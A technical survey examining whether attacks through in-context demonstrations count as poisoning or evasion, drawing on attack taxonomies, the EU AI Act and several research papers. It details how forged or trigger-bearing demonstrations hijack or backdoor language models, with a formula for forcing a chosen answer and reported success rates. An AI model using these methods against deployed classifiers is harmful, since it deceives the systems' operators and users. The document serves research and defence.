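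Huang and colleagues report a similar attack on a more realistic detector, which retrained every week on the previous week's network traffic after discarding whatever it had flagged as abnormal. The attacker added spurious traffic and increased the amount by between 1% and 15% each week, so the detector gradually came to classify it as normal. With weekly increases of 5% or 15%, the detector missed far more attacks within a few weeks. Smaller increases took longer but were less conspicuous. Huang and colleagues call this poisoning, although the detector was in use the whole time.

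### A learner that stores its examples

A nearest-neighbour classifier is a test case for a different assumption, that training data must affect a model's weights. It stores labelled examples and gives each new input the label of the most similar example, without fitting any weights.

Suppose the film website scores each review by subtracting the number of complaints from the number of compliments, and stores four reviews: 4 (positive), 2 (positive), −1 (negative) and −5 (negative). A new review with a score of −2 is closest to the one at −1, so the classifier calls it negative. If an outsider changes the label of the review at −1 to positive, the classifier calls the new review positive. It still calls a review at −4 negative, because the nearest neighbour is the one at −5. If the website corrects the label, the classifier immediately goes back to calling a review at −2 negative, without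 retraining.

On the functional reading, the attack is causative because the classifier bases its answers on the stored reviews. On the stage reading, it is causative if the outsider changes the label the day before the website launches the classifier, but exploratory if the outsider makes the same change a day later, with the same effect on the same reviews. The date may still matter to the website, which can test a classifier before launch more thoroughly than it can check every later change to the file. That is a reason to record when an attack happened, but it has no bearing on whether the reviews are training data.

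Under these definitions, a nearest-neighbour classifier can have training data even though it fits no weights. In the 2010 paper, $H$ can be any method of selecting a classifier from a dataset, so for the nearest-neighbour classifier, $H(X)$ is the rule "return the label of the closest point in $X$". The 2006 paper allows any representation of the resulting function and mentions, as an extreme case, a lookup table that records the answer to each training example. Such a table fits no weights either, yet the paper still refers to its examples as a training set.

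Producing that rule takes almost no computation, and nearly all the work happens when a new review arrives. One could equally well describe the classifier as a single function of the stored reviews and the new review. The functional reading requires a way to tell the data that the predictor comes from apart from the data it is applied to. That is easy here because the stored reviews are in a file, but a system that receives all its data at once may allow more than one way to divide it.

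The functional reading also risks being too broad. If any stored data that affect a program's output were training data, a bank's table of account balances would be training data for the program that displays them. In the game, the defender chooses $H$ to predict the labels of new inputs, which a lookup table does badly and the bank's program does not attempt. This suggests a narrower reading, on which data are training data if the system uses them as evidence about other inputs. A written rule such as "treat sarcastic reviews as negative" is harder to classify, since it affects many answers but is not an example.

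The two tests favour the functional reading of the original definitions, but they do not show that a language model uses demonstrations in this way.

### From causative to poisoning

The terms most researchers now use came later. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) adopted the division of attacks into causative ones, which manipulate training data, and exploratory ones, which exploit the classifier, and used "poisoning" in connection with it. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018), a history of the field, calls an attacker's influence causative if the attacker can manipulate both training and test data, and exploratory if only test data. It adds that these scenarios are more commonly known as poisoning and evasion.

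In their main table, they still sort attacks by the data that the attacker can change, as the 2006 taxonomy did, but in the text they write of "training-time poisoning" and "test-time evasion". The term "test data" comes from the usual way of evaluating a classifier, in which researchers split a fixed dataset in two, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. In that setting, the kind of data always matches the time of the attack, so sorting attacks by either one gives the same categories. This was also true of most of the neural networks that made evasion famous after 2014, when, as Biggio and Roli note, researchers began fooling trained image classifiers with barely visible changes to pictures.

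Classifying an attack by when it happens, rather than by how the data is used, changes the result only for systems that do not separate training from deployment, such as the two in the tests above. A switch between these criteria is therefore easy to overlook.

### Prompt attacks in current schemes

The schemes that companies and regulators use today have had to cover attacks through prompts. Vassilev and colleagues largely follow the stage reading. For systems that make predictions, they place poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage, when the model receives "new, unlabeled data samples". Demonstrations fit this description poorly because they are labelled examples that arrive after deployment.

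The NIST terminology divides attacks on text-generating systems into those during training, which usually consists of pre-training and fine-tuning, and those during inference, when the model answers. Prompt injection is an inference attack in which text in the prompt overrides the application developer's instructions. Vassilev and colleagues attribute many of these attacks to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. In indirect prompt injection, a third party, rather than the user, plants the text in a document or web page that the application puts into the prompt.

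They also classify attacks by capability. "Training data control" means that the attacker can insert or modify training samples, and "resource control" means that the attacker can modify material the model takes in while running. The outsider who falsifies a review has training data control if the website uses the file for fine-tuning and resource control if it uses the file for prompts, even though the edit is the same.

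This second criterion sometimes conflicts with the first. Vassilev and colleagues list attacks on network anomaly detection as examples of poisoning, and the detectors described above retrained while in use. For such learners, control of the training data seems to determine whether an attack counts as poisoning, and the training stage has to be understood loosely.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, has separate entries for poisoning training data and for prompt injection. It also has an entry for "RAG poisoning", in which the attacker plants content in the documents that an application retrieves and adds to its prompts. Like the stage reading, the catalogue separates training data from the input a model receives while running, but it uses "poisoning" both for attacks on training data and for tampering with a source that the application trusts.

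The software-security organisation OWASP ranks the main risks of applications built on language models. Its 2025 list puts prompt injection first and "data and model poisoning" fourth. The latter covers the manipulation of data used for pre-training, fine-tuning and embedding. Embedding converts texts into vectors, which many applications use to find documents relevant to a prompt. The corresponding 2023 entry was called "training data poisoning". OWASP still arranges the category by stages of a model's life, but the newer version includes data that may never change the language model's weights. A separate OWASP list for AI agents includes memory and context poisoning.

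The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a third position. Article 3 defines training data as "data used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters". It defines input data as data that a system receives or directly acquires and uses to produce an output. Neither definition mentions deployment, so the Act does not adopt the stage reading. Its definition of training data is functional, but narrower than the taxonomy's because it covers only data used to fit parameters.

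If an online learner adjusts its parameters in response to a message, the message can be input data when the system classifies it and training data when the system learns from it. Under a literal reading of the Act, the reviews stored by a nearest-neighbour classifier are not training data because the classifier has no parameters to fit. Demonstrations in a prompt fit the definition of input data. Even if the comparison with gradient descent is correct, an implicit update would not obviously turn them into training data, because it leaves all the stored parameters unchanged.

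Article 15 of the Act, on the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, uses the same division. It defines data poisoning as an attempt to manipulate the training data set, and model evasion as the use of inputs designed to make the model err. A falsified demonstration fits the second definition more easily than the first. However, a single duty covers both kinds of attack and requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to them where appropriate. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market must also limit the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.

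## What malicious demonstrations do to in-context learners

The effect of a malicious demonstration, one that an attacker has written or altered, is easiest to calculate for the attention layer that performs one step of gradient descent. Given the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), that layer behaves like a line with a slope of 2 and answers the query 3 with 6. If an attacker changes (2, 4) to (2, −6), the slope becomes

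$$0.2\,\big[2\cdot 1 + (-6)\cdot 2\big] = -2,$$

and the answer becomes −6. Every other query gets the reverse of its right answer too, so 5 gives −10 instead of 10. An attacker who leaves the demonstrations alone and changes the query from 3 to −3 also gets −6, but this affects only one answer.

The new line fits neither demonstration, because it is a compromise between a true example and a false one. Least squares gives the same slope of −2.

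The damage depends on how many true examples surround the false one. Suppose the prompt contains 20 demonstrations, ten copies of each true pair, and the learning rate stays the same. Changing one copy of (2, 4) to (2, −6) lowers the slope only to 1.6, so the prediction for query 3 is 4.8. To bring the slope back to −2, the attacker must change all ten copies.

### Forcing a chosen answer

Some attackers try to make the model give a particular wrong answer, which Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues call a hijacking attack in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024). In the example with two demonstrations, an attacker who wants the answer 30 for the query 3 can change (2, 4) to (2, 24). The slope is then 0.2 × (2 + 48) = 10, so the answer is 3 × 10 = 30.

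Theorem 4.1 of the paper shows that one replaced demonstration is always enough for a single layer of linear attention trained on regression problems without noise. After such training, the layer's answer to a query $x$ is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{M}\Big(y_{\text{adv}}\,x_{\text{adv}} + \sum_{i=2}^{M} y_i x_i\Big)^{T} W x ,$$

where $M$ is the number of demonstrations, $(x_{\text{adv}}, y_{\text{adv}})$ is the forged one, and the matrix $W$ combines the layer's trained weights. The forged answer $y_{\text{adv}}$ appears only once. An attacker who wants the output $y_{\text{bad}}$ can therefore solve for it:

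$$y_{\text{adv}} = \frac{M\,y_{\text{bad}} - \sum_{i=2}^{M} y_i x_i^{T} W x}{x_{\text{adv}}^{T} W x} .$$

The formula fails only if the denominator is zero, which has probability zero when the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution. The attacker can also keep any nonzero answer and solve for the input instead. The theorem applies at every point in training, so more training on ordinary prompts does not remove the weakness. Anwar and colleagues attribute it to the algorithm the layer learned, which works well on clean data but cannot identify and remove outliers.

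The theorem doesn't limit how large the forged values can be. With 20 demonstrations instead of two, the attacker would need to change one copy of (2, 4) to (2, 204) to get the answer 30, and a simple check for extreme values would catch that. The attacker can draw the forged input from the same distribution as the others or give the forged example an ordinary answer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the attacker can do both at once.

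The attacker in the theorem also knows the query, since the formula contains $x$. Someone who falsifies a review in the film website's file does not know which reviews the website will later ask about. However, the same equation implies that an attacker does not need the query if they know the other demonstrations and can choose both parts of the forged pair. The product $y_{\text{adv}}x_{\text{adv}}$ can be any vector, so if $W$ is invertible, one pair can cancel the contribution of all the true examples and replace it with any linear rule. An attacker who can change only the answer has less control when inputs have several dimensions, because the forged example then shifts the rule only along the direction of its own input.

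### Forged examples in deeper transformers

Anwar and colleagues also attacked transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They trained these models only on regression problems with 20 input dimensions and 40 examples per prompt. No formula gives the forged values for such a model, so they picked some of the examples, set the values under attack to zero, and adjusted those values by gradient descent to bring the model's answer closer to the target. This attack requires access to both the model's weights and the query.

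In an eight-layer model, changing the input of one example brought the model's answer very close to the target. Changing only the answers usually required altering several examples, although one was enough in linear attention. Changing both the input and the answer of an example worked slightly better than changing the input alone.

Longer prompts made the models less vulnerable when the number of forged examples stayed the same, but the models were about equally vulnerable at different prompt lengths when the attacker controlled the same proportion of the examples. The same thing happens in the line-fitting example, where changing one pair in two and changing ten in 20 both give a slope of −2 because the layer averages the contributions. For the deeper models this is an experimental finding, and each model was tested on prompts of the length it had been trained on.

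Adversarial training made the models much more robust. For each training prompt, the researchers forged new examples and trained the model to predict the true value despite them. Models that received 100,000 steps of this after ordinary training did about as well as models trained this way from the start for 500,000 steps. Models trained against three forged examples could often withstand seven, especially when the attack changed inputs. Accuracy on clean prompts fell moderately after training against false answers and very little after training against false inputs.

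A transformer can therefore learn a procedure that is less sensitive to bad examples than one step of gradient descent or least squares. But protection against one type of attack carried over only partly to others. For example, training against false answers gave only modest protection against false inputs. Anwar and colleagues also urge caution because linear regression is much simpler than the tasks language models perform.

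### Attacks that miss their target

Learners that respond the same way to changed data should be vulnerable to the same attacks. Anwar and colleagues used this to test whether the GPT-2-style models perform one step of gradient descent. They built attacks with the formulas from Theorem 4.1 and ran them on several models. A trained one-layer linear transformer gave almost exactly the target answers. The GPT-2-style models became much less accurate, but their answers were not close to the target, regardless of how many layers they had.

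The results for least squares were less clear-cut. The researchers created prompts to hijack a least-squares solver, gave them to the transformers, and compared the two sets of predictions. They then did the reverse, giving the solver prompts created to hijack the transformers. In both cases the predictions moved further apart as the target became more unusual, but they differed much more on the prompts created to hijack the transformers. Some of the transformers made predictions similar to the solver's on the prompts created to hijack the solver. The transformers therefore seem to share some of the weaknesses of least squares and to have others of their own.

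These experiments, which change the content of the examples and not just their order, are good evidence that the deeper models do not compute the same function as one step of gradient descent with the weights the formula assumes, but they don't rule out every gradient-based algorithm. In the earlier example, the forged pair (2, 24) produces the answer 30 when the learning rate is 0.4. A layer with a learning rate of 0.5 would answer 37.5, so the attack would miss its target even though both layers perform one step of gradient descent. This happens because an extreme example magnifies the effect of a small difference in learning rate.

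An attack's failure to transfer between two models does not necessarily mean that they use different kinds of algorithm. Anwar and colleagues trained several copies of the same transformer architecture on the same kind of data, with different random starting weights. Attacks transferred well between copies with three or six layers, but increasingly badly between larger ones, although the copies were similarly accurate on ordinary prompts. The researchers suggest that the larger copies might use different kinds of algorithm, but acknowledge that they might also use the same algorithm with different parameters.

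Failed transfer is less of an obstacle for an attacker who only wants to make answers wrong, because the attacks derived from gradient descent still caused large errors in the GPT-2-style models.

### True examples that mislead

Malicious demonstrations can be correct, as in the attack studied in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*. The model must assign points to one of two classes separated by a straight boundary. The attacker moves the query to the nearest point on the boundary and gives that point the label of the class opposite the query's. This label is correct for a point just across the boundary, and the proof treats the limit in which the point's distance from the boundary shrinks to zero. The prompt consists of many copies of this one example. The attacker again needs the query to construct the example.

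Unlike the regression models above, these models have useful prior knowledge. The hidden rules in training cluster around an average rule, so the models can often classify a query correctly without any demonstrations. Copies of the misleading example pull them away from this prior knowledge. In experiments with linear transformers, accuracy fell towards 50% as the number of copies grew, but it fell more slowly in deeper models and in models trained on longer prompts.

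The paper's explanation treats an $L$-layer model as $L$ steps of gradient descent with the best possible learning rate. That rate is lower when the model has more layers or when its training prompts were longer. Depth then affects the bound on the error through the factor

$$\left(1-\frac{a}{L}\right)^{L},$$

where $a$ grows with the number of misleading examples and shrinks with the length of the training prompts. The factor measures how much of the model's original disagreement with the misleading example remains after all the steps, so a larger value is better. For $a = 0.5$, it is 0.50 with one layer and 0.60 with eight, and it can never exceed 0.61. Most of the benefit that this bound predicts therefore comes from the first few layers.

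The paper also reports an informal test on GPT-2. All three versions correctly named tennis as Rafael Nadal's best sport. Repeating a true sentence about how bad he is at basketball eventually made them answer "basketball". This took two repetitions in the 12-layer version, eight in the 24-layer and 11 in the 36-layer. The larger versions also have wider layers and more weights, so depth may not be the only cause of the difference.

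Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from depth. The two results are compatible because the attacks differ. The classification attack uses the same kind of example against every model, while Anwar and colleagues searched for new values for each model, without a comparable restriction. Their regression models also had no useful average rule to start from, because the hidden rules they were trained on were scattered around zero.

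### Altered wording in language models

ICLPoison, an attack on language models by He and colleagues, alters examples in the pool that prompts draw on, and it needs neither the query nor false labels. It targets the model's hidden states, the vectors that its layers compute for the last token of the prompt. Earlier research had suggested that these vectors encode the task the model infers from its demonstrations.

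To alter an example, the attacker puts it in front of a stand-in query and runs the prompt through an open model. A search program then looks for changes that shift the hidden states as much as possible in every layer. It can replace up to five words, replace up to five characters or add up to five tokens. He and colleagues tested the altered examples in prompts with five demonstrations. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, on film-review sentiment (SST-2) and news topics (AG News) after the attacker had altered all the examples in the pool. The "random labels" column gives the accuracy when the examples kept their wording but received random labels.

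| Model and task | Clean | Random labels | Words replaced | Characters replaced | Tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, sentiment | 88.6 | 82.1 | 18.5 | 26.8 | 20.4 |
| Llama2-7B, news topics | 73.2 | 57.0 | 13.6 | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4, sentiment | 95.1 | 92.5 | 81.5 | 86.1 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4, news topics | 90.4 | 87.3 | 83.2 | 83.1 | 84.7 |

Random labels did much less harm than small wording changes that kept the correct labels. When fitting a line to data, by contrast, the labels matter most and a slight change to an input has a slight effect. This difference suggests that the attack mainly disrupts how the model processes the prompt, rather than giving it misleading evidence about the task.

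The scores for Llama2-7B are also lower than random guessing would produce, which is about 50% when the labels are "positive" and "negative" and about 25% when they are four news topics. Either the model systematically gave wrong labels or it often produced output that wasn't one of the labels. The second explanation seems more likely, because the scores were similarly low on tasks with two, three and four labels.

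GPT-4 lost much less accuracy, but the attacker had no access to GPT-4's hidden states and used examples tailored to Llama2-7B. The smaller loss may therefore reflect an attack built for a different model as well as GPT-4's greater robustness.

An outsider would rarely control the whole pool. When the attacker altered only 10% of it, Llama2-7B's sentiment accuracy fell by over 7 points. Altering 20% lowered it by 15. If each prompt draws five examples at random, about 41% of prompts contain at least one altered example when 10% of the pool is altered, and about 67% do when 20% is. Assuming the other prompts were unaffected, accuracy on the prompts with altered examples fell by roughly 20 points on average.

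He and colleagues also tried having GPT-4 rewrite the altered examples before use. For Llama2-7B on sentiment, rewriting raised accuracy from 20.4% to 80.2% after the attack that adds tokens, but only from 18.5% to 52.1% after the attack that replaces words. Added tokens are usually irrelevant to the sentence, so a rewrite tends to drop them, whereas a substituted synonym is part of the sentence's meaning.

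### True labels and a hidden trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that stays hidden until the input contains a particular feature, called a trigger. Attackers usually create one by corrupting a model's training data. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, created one with demonstrations alone. In the first version of their attack, ICLAttack, the attacker adds a harmless sentence to some of the negative reviews in the prompt without changing their labels. The model then tends to classify a positive review as negative if it contains the same sentence. In the second version, the trigger is the wording of the template around the review, so the attacker does not need to change what the user wrote.

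This attack, unlike ICLPoison, works much as one would expect if the model learned from its examples. Suppose that two numbers describe each review. The first is its sentiment, and the second is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. Two positive reviews have the values (0.5, 0) and the label +1, and two negative ones have the values (−0.5, 1) and the label −1. One step of gradient descent from zero produces weights proportional to the sum of each input multiplied by its label:

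$$2\,(0.5,\,0) - 2\,(-0.5,\,1) = (2,\,-2).$$

A new positive review without the trigger scores 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the classifier correctly calls it positive. With the trigger, it scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the classifier calls it negative. A negative review without the trigger scores −1, which is also correct. All four labels are correct, but the trigger appears only in negative reviews, so the procedure treats it as evidence that a review is negative.

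The effect was strong in language models. Zhao and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class when the trigger is present. It averaged 95.0% across three classification datasets for OPT, a family of models from Meta. For Falcon, a model with 180 billion weights, the version of the attack with an added sentence had a success rate of 86.6% on SST-2. Accuracy on inputs without the trigger changed little, so the attack would be hard to notice in ordinary testing.

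One result doesn't fit the simple calculation, which doesn't depend on the trigger's position. In the OPT model with 6.7 billion weights, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time when the trigger sentence came at the end of each review, but only 36.2% when it came at the beginning and 19.8% when its position varied. The model may have relied on the text just before the label instead of treating the trigger as a property of the whole review. That would be a less general kind of learning than fitting a classifier.

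This attacker also has more power than the outsider with access to the file. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker controls how the application builds its prompts. For the attack to work, the trigger must be in the query or in the template around it, and altering the demonstrations alone leaves most answers correct.

Fine-tuning can also plant backdoors in a model. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Kandpal and colleagues, who put triggers into training samples, fine-tuned a model on them and reached a success rate of nearly 100%. The similar success rates do not show that the two attacks work in the same way, since the researchers did not give one model the same altered examples both in a prompt and through fine-tuning.

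### Competition between two tasks

Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, explain these backdoors with a version of the Bayesian account, in which the model infers its task from the demonstrations. Their dual-learning hypothesis is that poisoned demonstrations suggest both the real task and the attacker's, and that the model's output is a mixture of the two. Their analysis assumes this hypothesis rather than establishing it.

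From this they derive an upper limit on the probability that the attack succeeds. Let $r$ be the probability of the real task divided by the probability of the attacker's task, given the demonstrations. The limit is

$$\frac{1}{r+1}, \qquad r \propto r_0\, p^{m} c^{\,n},$$

where $r_0$ is the ratio before the model has seen any demonstrations. Each of the $m$ poisoned demonstrations multiplies the ratio by $p$, which is less than 1, and each of the $n$ clean ones multiplies it by $c$, which is at least 1. If $r_0 = 20$, $p = 0.1$ and $c = 2$, four poisoned and six clean demonstrations give a limit of 89% (taking the two sides as equal). Six more clean demonstrations lower it to 11%.

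The proof of the limit requires the probabilities of the two tasks to be independent, which is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. If the model considers only two tasks, their probabilities add up to one, so each determines the other. The formula is therefore better understood as a reason to try a particular defence than as a guarantee about any model.

The Bayesian formula also makes a different prediction from the line-fitting example. Doubling both kinds of demonstration leaves a fitted line unchanged, because the share of false examples is the same. In the Bayesian formula, the evidence multiplies, so going from four poisoned and 12 clean demonstrations to eight and 24 raises the limit from 11% to 23%. Testing backdoors in longer prompts with a fixed share of poisoned examples could help distinguish the two accounts.

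The defence, also called ICLShield, adds clean demonstrations to the prompt. Half are those most similar to the poisoned demonstrations, and half are those the model labels correctly with the most confidence. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need examples that the attacker has not touched. Ren and colleagues compared ICLShield with two existing defences, one that removes words that look out of place and one that translates the text into another language and back. In their tests on open models, those two lowered the attack success rate by about 3 percentage points on average, while ICLShield lowered it by 29.

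ICLShield's protection against ICLAttack on SST-2 varied widely between models. In Llama-3-8B, it reduced the attack's success rate from 47.6% to 17.2% and left accuracy almost unchanged. In the largest OPT model, with 66 billion weights, the success rate fell only from 100% to 76.4%, while accuracy dropped from 87.6% to 68.6%. One model's accuracy on news topics fell from 69.1% to 51.9%. Adding clean examples, as ICLShield does, can therefore make a classifier worse at its ordinary task. Ren and colleagues found that six clean examples were a good compromise between protection and prompt length in one small model.

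They also tested BadChain, an attack that adds a false step to the worked reasoning in some demonstrations. On school mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B reproduced the false step in 98.3% of its responses and gave the attacker's intended answer in 69.1%. With the defence, these figures fell to 64.3% and 47.5%. A few bad examples can therefore change not only the label a model chooses but also how it reasons through a problem.

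More recent models were less vulnerable to ICLAttack. On SST-2, it succeeded in 93.3% of cases against Llama-2-7B but only 47.6% against Llama-3-8B, a newer model of similar size. It succeeded against GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2024, in 7.2% of cases on SST-2 and 11.8% on news topics, with no defence in place. Some of these successes may be ordinary mistakes, since GPT-4o misclassified about 10% of the clean news items. Ren and colleagues did not tailor the attack to GPT-4o, and one designed for it might succeed more often. Still, success rates above 90% against models from 2022 and 2023 are poor evidence of how vulnerable the leading models of 2026 are.

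### Attacks through the query

An attacker who cannot change the demonstrations can still try to mislead the model through the query. In *ICL-Evader*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who tries to get a harmful text past a classifier made up of a language model and a prompt with correct demonstrations. (This He is not the first author of ICLPoison.) They call the attack "zero-query" because the attacker cannot test texts on the classifier beforehand.

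They describe three strategies, in which the attacker inserts a false statement about what kind of text it is, imitates the prompt's format to blur the boundary between demonstrations and query, or buries the harmful part in a large amount of harmless text. The researchers measured success as the drop in the share of harmful texts that the classifier caught. The drop reached 95.3 percentage points for sentiment, where negative reviews counted as harmful, and 88.4 points for toxic comments. Older attacks that swap words or characters achieved at most a few points under the same conditions. These figures are not directly comparable with ICLAttack's success rates, which measure how often a trigger leads to one particular label.

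The false statement and the buried text work like changing the query from 3 to −3. The demonstrations stay true, and the next user's text gets the same answer as before. The attack that imitates the prompt's format is harder to distinguish from an attack on demonstrations. The model receives the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, and only position and layout make part of that sequence a demonstration. If the attacker's text looks enough like an example with an answer, the model may treat it as one, even though it arrived in the query's place.

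The defences differ with the attack. Randomising the separators between parts of the prompt makes its format harder to imitate. In a classifier for illicit advertising, this reduced the success of the attack that imitates the format by up to 99.1%. Against false statements, *ICL-Evader* adds demonstrations that contain similar statements but carry the correct label. In the classifier for toxic comments, this lowered the attack's success from 62.2% to 4.6% and reduced accuracy by 2.4%. The method resembles the adversarial training of the regression models, except that the attacked examples go into the prompt and the weights don't change. It therefore relies on the same sensitivity to demonstrations that attackers exploit.

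## Does learning from demonstrations make the attack poisoning

*ICLPoison* uses "poisoning" for changes to demonstrations, and *ICL-Evader* uses "evasion" for changes to the query. Neither term depends on what happens inside the model. The dispute about gradient descent affects the choice between them only if it supports one of the two arguments below. The numbered steps in those arguments are a reconstruction, not any author's wording.

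The argument for "poisoning" is:

1. An attack is causative if it corrupts the data from which a learner forms its predictor.
2. A language model forms its predictor for the query from the demonstrations, as the gradient-descent results are said to show.
3. Malicious demonstrations corrupt that data.
4. Malicious demonstrations are therefore a causative attack, which is another name for poisoning.

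The opposing argument is:

1. An attack is causative only if it alters training. An attack that gives a trained model a misleading input is exploratory.
2. Training ends before the prompt arrives, and the forward pass leaves the weights unchanged.
3. Demonstrations are part of the model's input.
4. Malicious demonstrations are therefore an exploratory attack, and specifically evasion.

Each conclusion follows from its premises. The opening premises restate the functional and stage readings of "causative", and the original definitions support the functional reading. The argument for "poisoning" therefore depends mainly on whether a model forms its predictor from demonstrations and whether gradient descent is involved.

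Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, give a similar reason for using the label but don't mention gradient descent. They study image classifiers trained on many small tasks so that the classifiers can adapt to a new task from a few labelled images, called the support set. They call altering the support set poisoning because the model uses those images to make its predictions, and they note that the attack comes after the original training has ended. *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (2021) also refers to "poisoning" support sets.

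### Learners without gradient descent

Poisoning does not require gradient descent. An attacker can poison a nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, which only stores its examples. Barreno and colleagues describe two further cases, both attacks on Polygraph, a virus detector that learns from malicious samples. One version of Polygraph looks for features that all the malicious samples share. An attacker can add the same irrelevant features to every sample, so that the detector treats them as essential, and then leave them out of the real attack. Another version resembles naive Bayes, which applies Bayes' rule as if each feature were independent evidence. Irrelevant features in the malicious samples can lead this version to block harmless traffic that contains them. Neither version needs gradient descent, but Barreno and colleagues classify both attacks as causative.

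Oldewage and colleagues mainly attacked Simple CNAPs, in which separate networks compute the classifier's settings from the support set without gradient steps. They altered a fifth of the support images by amounts meant to be imperceptible and left the labels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy on new images fell from 64.6% to 13.5%. They report similar results for MAML, which adapts by gradient descent, and for Prototypical Networks, which use a nearest-neighbour method. It would be odd to call the attack poisoning only when it is used against MAML.

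*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) compares prompting with training more directly. A tabular foundation model receives a table of labelled rows, called the context, and predicts the label of a new row in one forward pass. The attacker replaces a row of the context with an exact copy of the new row, but with the wrong label. In tests of two such models across 30 datasets, one copy reversed an average of 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies reversed 94% and 97%.

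Alparslan also trained three conventional classifiers on the same altered tables. One false row reversed 98.7% of the correct predictions of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and 52% of those of CatBoost, which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. It reversed only 1.8% of those of logistic regression, which fits one weight per feature. Logistic regression is the most similar of the three to the line-fitting example but was the hardest to mislead, though it was also less accurate than the tabular models on clean data. All three cases are poisoning on either reading, because the false row was in the training set. How closely a learner resembles line fitting therefore does not determine whether an attack is poisoning or how well it works.

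### An update for every text

Gradient descent might still be sufficient, and if so, showing that a model performs it would settle the question. The exact identity found by Dherin and colleagues can't settle it, because it holds for any text and any weights.

If a text counted as training data whenever it had an implicit update, an application's instructions would be training data, and so would most of the query. When the model processes the last word of "I wanted my money back", the earlier words are context and have an implicit update, just as the false review does. Anyone who misled a model with more than one token, including a spammer who misspells a word, would then be carrying out a causative attack, so the distinction between causative and exploratory attacks would be useless for language models.

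Some authors use "poisoning" very broadly for other reasons. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* defines it as an attack on the training phase, but its chapter on language models also covers prompt injection.

The constructions by von Oswald and colleagues are a better candidate, because in them the examples determine an error that the update reduces. But corrupting data is not always poisoning, even when a system really does run gradient descent on it. A phone app might straighten photographs of documents by using gradient descent to fit a line to the dark points along the edge of the page. Someone could make it fit the wrong line by sticking black tape to the desk. It would be more natural to call this a misleading input than poisoned training data, because the app uses the points only to process the photograph they came from.

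Demonstrations have a different role, because the website supplies them as evidence about reviews it has not yet seen. The second premise of the argument for "poisoning" should therefore be that the model uses demonstrations as evidence about how to answer other inputs. Researchers can test this experimentally without identifying the algorithm.

### Which training has ended

The opposing argument is correct that the weights are fixed and that demonstrations are input. But the nearest-neighbour classifier and the detector that keeps learning while in use show that neither fact rules out poisoning. The argument therefore depends on the claim that training has ended, which is true of the language model but may not be true of the classifier that the website builds with it.

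In the game that Barreno and colleagues use to define the two types of attack, a procedure $H$ turns data $X$ into a predictor $f$, which then receives the inputs $E$. A language model with demonstrations fits this scheme in two ways:

| | The language model | The website's review classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning procedure, $H$** | Original training | Putting labelled reviews into the model's prompt |
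| **Data, $X$** | Training text | Demonstrations |
| **Predictor, $f$** | $M_{\Theta_0}$ | $M_{\Theta_0}(S_1,\dots,S_N,\,\cdot\,)$ |
| **Inputs, $E$** | Whole prompts | New reviews |
| **What the false review changes** | $E$ | $X$ |

The dot marks where a new review goes. The false review is both a misleading input to the language model and a false training example for the website's classifier. The two arguments reach different conclusions because they are about different learners. Barreno and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from applying their definitions to a system that contains one learner inside another.

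Forming a predictor from one input and applying it to another should count as learning only if the first input contains examples of the task. Without this condition, any program with two inputs could be described as learning. A calculator would "learn" from the number 5 how to add 5 to other numbers, though the 5 is not an example of anything. A labelled review meets the condition because it is an example of how to label reviews. The right-hand column is justified only if the model actually uses the reviews as examples.

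Alparslan finds a similar ambiguity under the EU's AI Act and leaves the legal classification open. No parameters are fitted to a tabular model's context, but the context contains the observations from which the model infers the answer.

### Effects that end with the prompt

Another objection to "poisoning" is that a false demonstration lacks the lasting effect of false training data. In Alparslan's comparison, if someone deletes the false row, the tabular models stop using it at the next prediction, but the random forest keeps the error until someone retrains it. Alparslan concludes that what is new about these models is when the data take effect, not the type of vulnerability. The difference is also smaller if developers retrain often, since a random forest rebuilt hourly from corrected data keeps the error for an hour at most. If an operator chooses a context once and uses it for every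 later prediction, a false row in it can remain effective indefinitely. Persistence therefore depends on how often the operator replaces the data or the model, as well as on how the model learns.

A narrower version of the objection is that a prompt usually contains one query, so the model never forms a reusable predictor. The best reply is that the same demonstrations would also affect the answer to a different query, and the website may include them in the prompts for thousands of reviews. This reply is weaker if the application chooses new demonstrations for every query, because the predictor then exists for only one answer and the attack is harder to distinguish from a misleading input.

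### Recognising a task

If demonstrations only help a model recognise a task it already knows, it is less clear that the model forms a predictor from them. Random labels in the demonstrations often do little harm, which supports this objection.

He et al. call their ICLPoison attack poisoning while adopting a Bayesian account of this type. They write that in-context learning has no explicit training objective for an attacker to target, so standard poisoning methods cannot be applied directly. Their use of the word "poisoning" therefore does not depend on gradient descent.

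The best reply to the objection is that recognising a task can also be learning. A model that uses demonstrations to choose between ordinary and reversed sentiment labels is selecting a predictor from data, as Barreno and colleagues' definition requires, even if it could already do both tasks. If a false label changes neither the choice nor any answer, the attack has failed, and it hardly matters whether it counts as poisoning.

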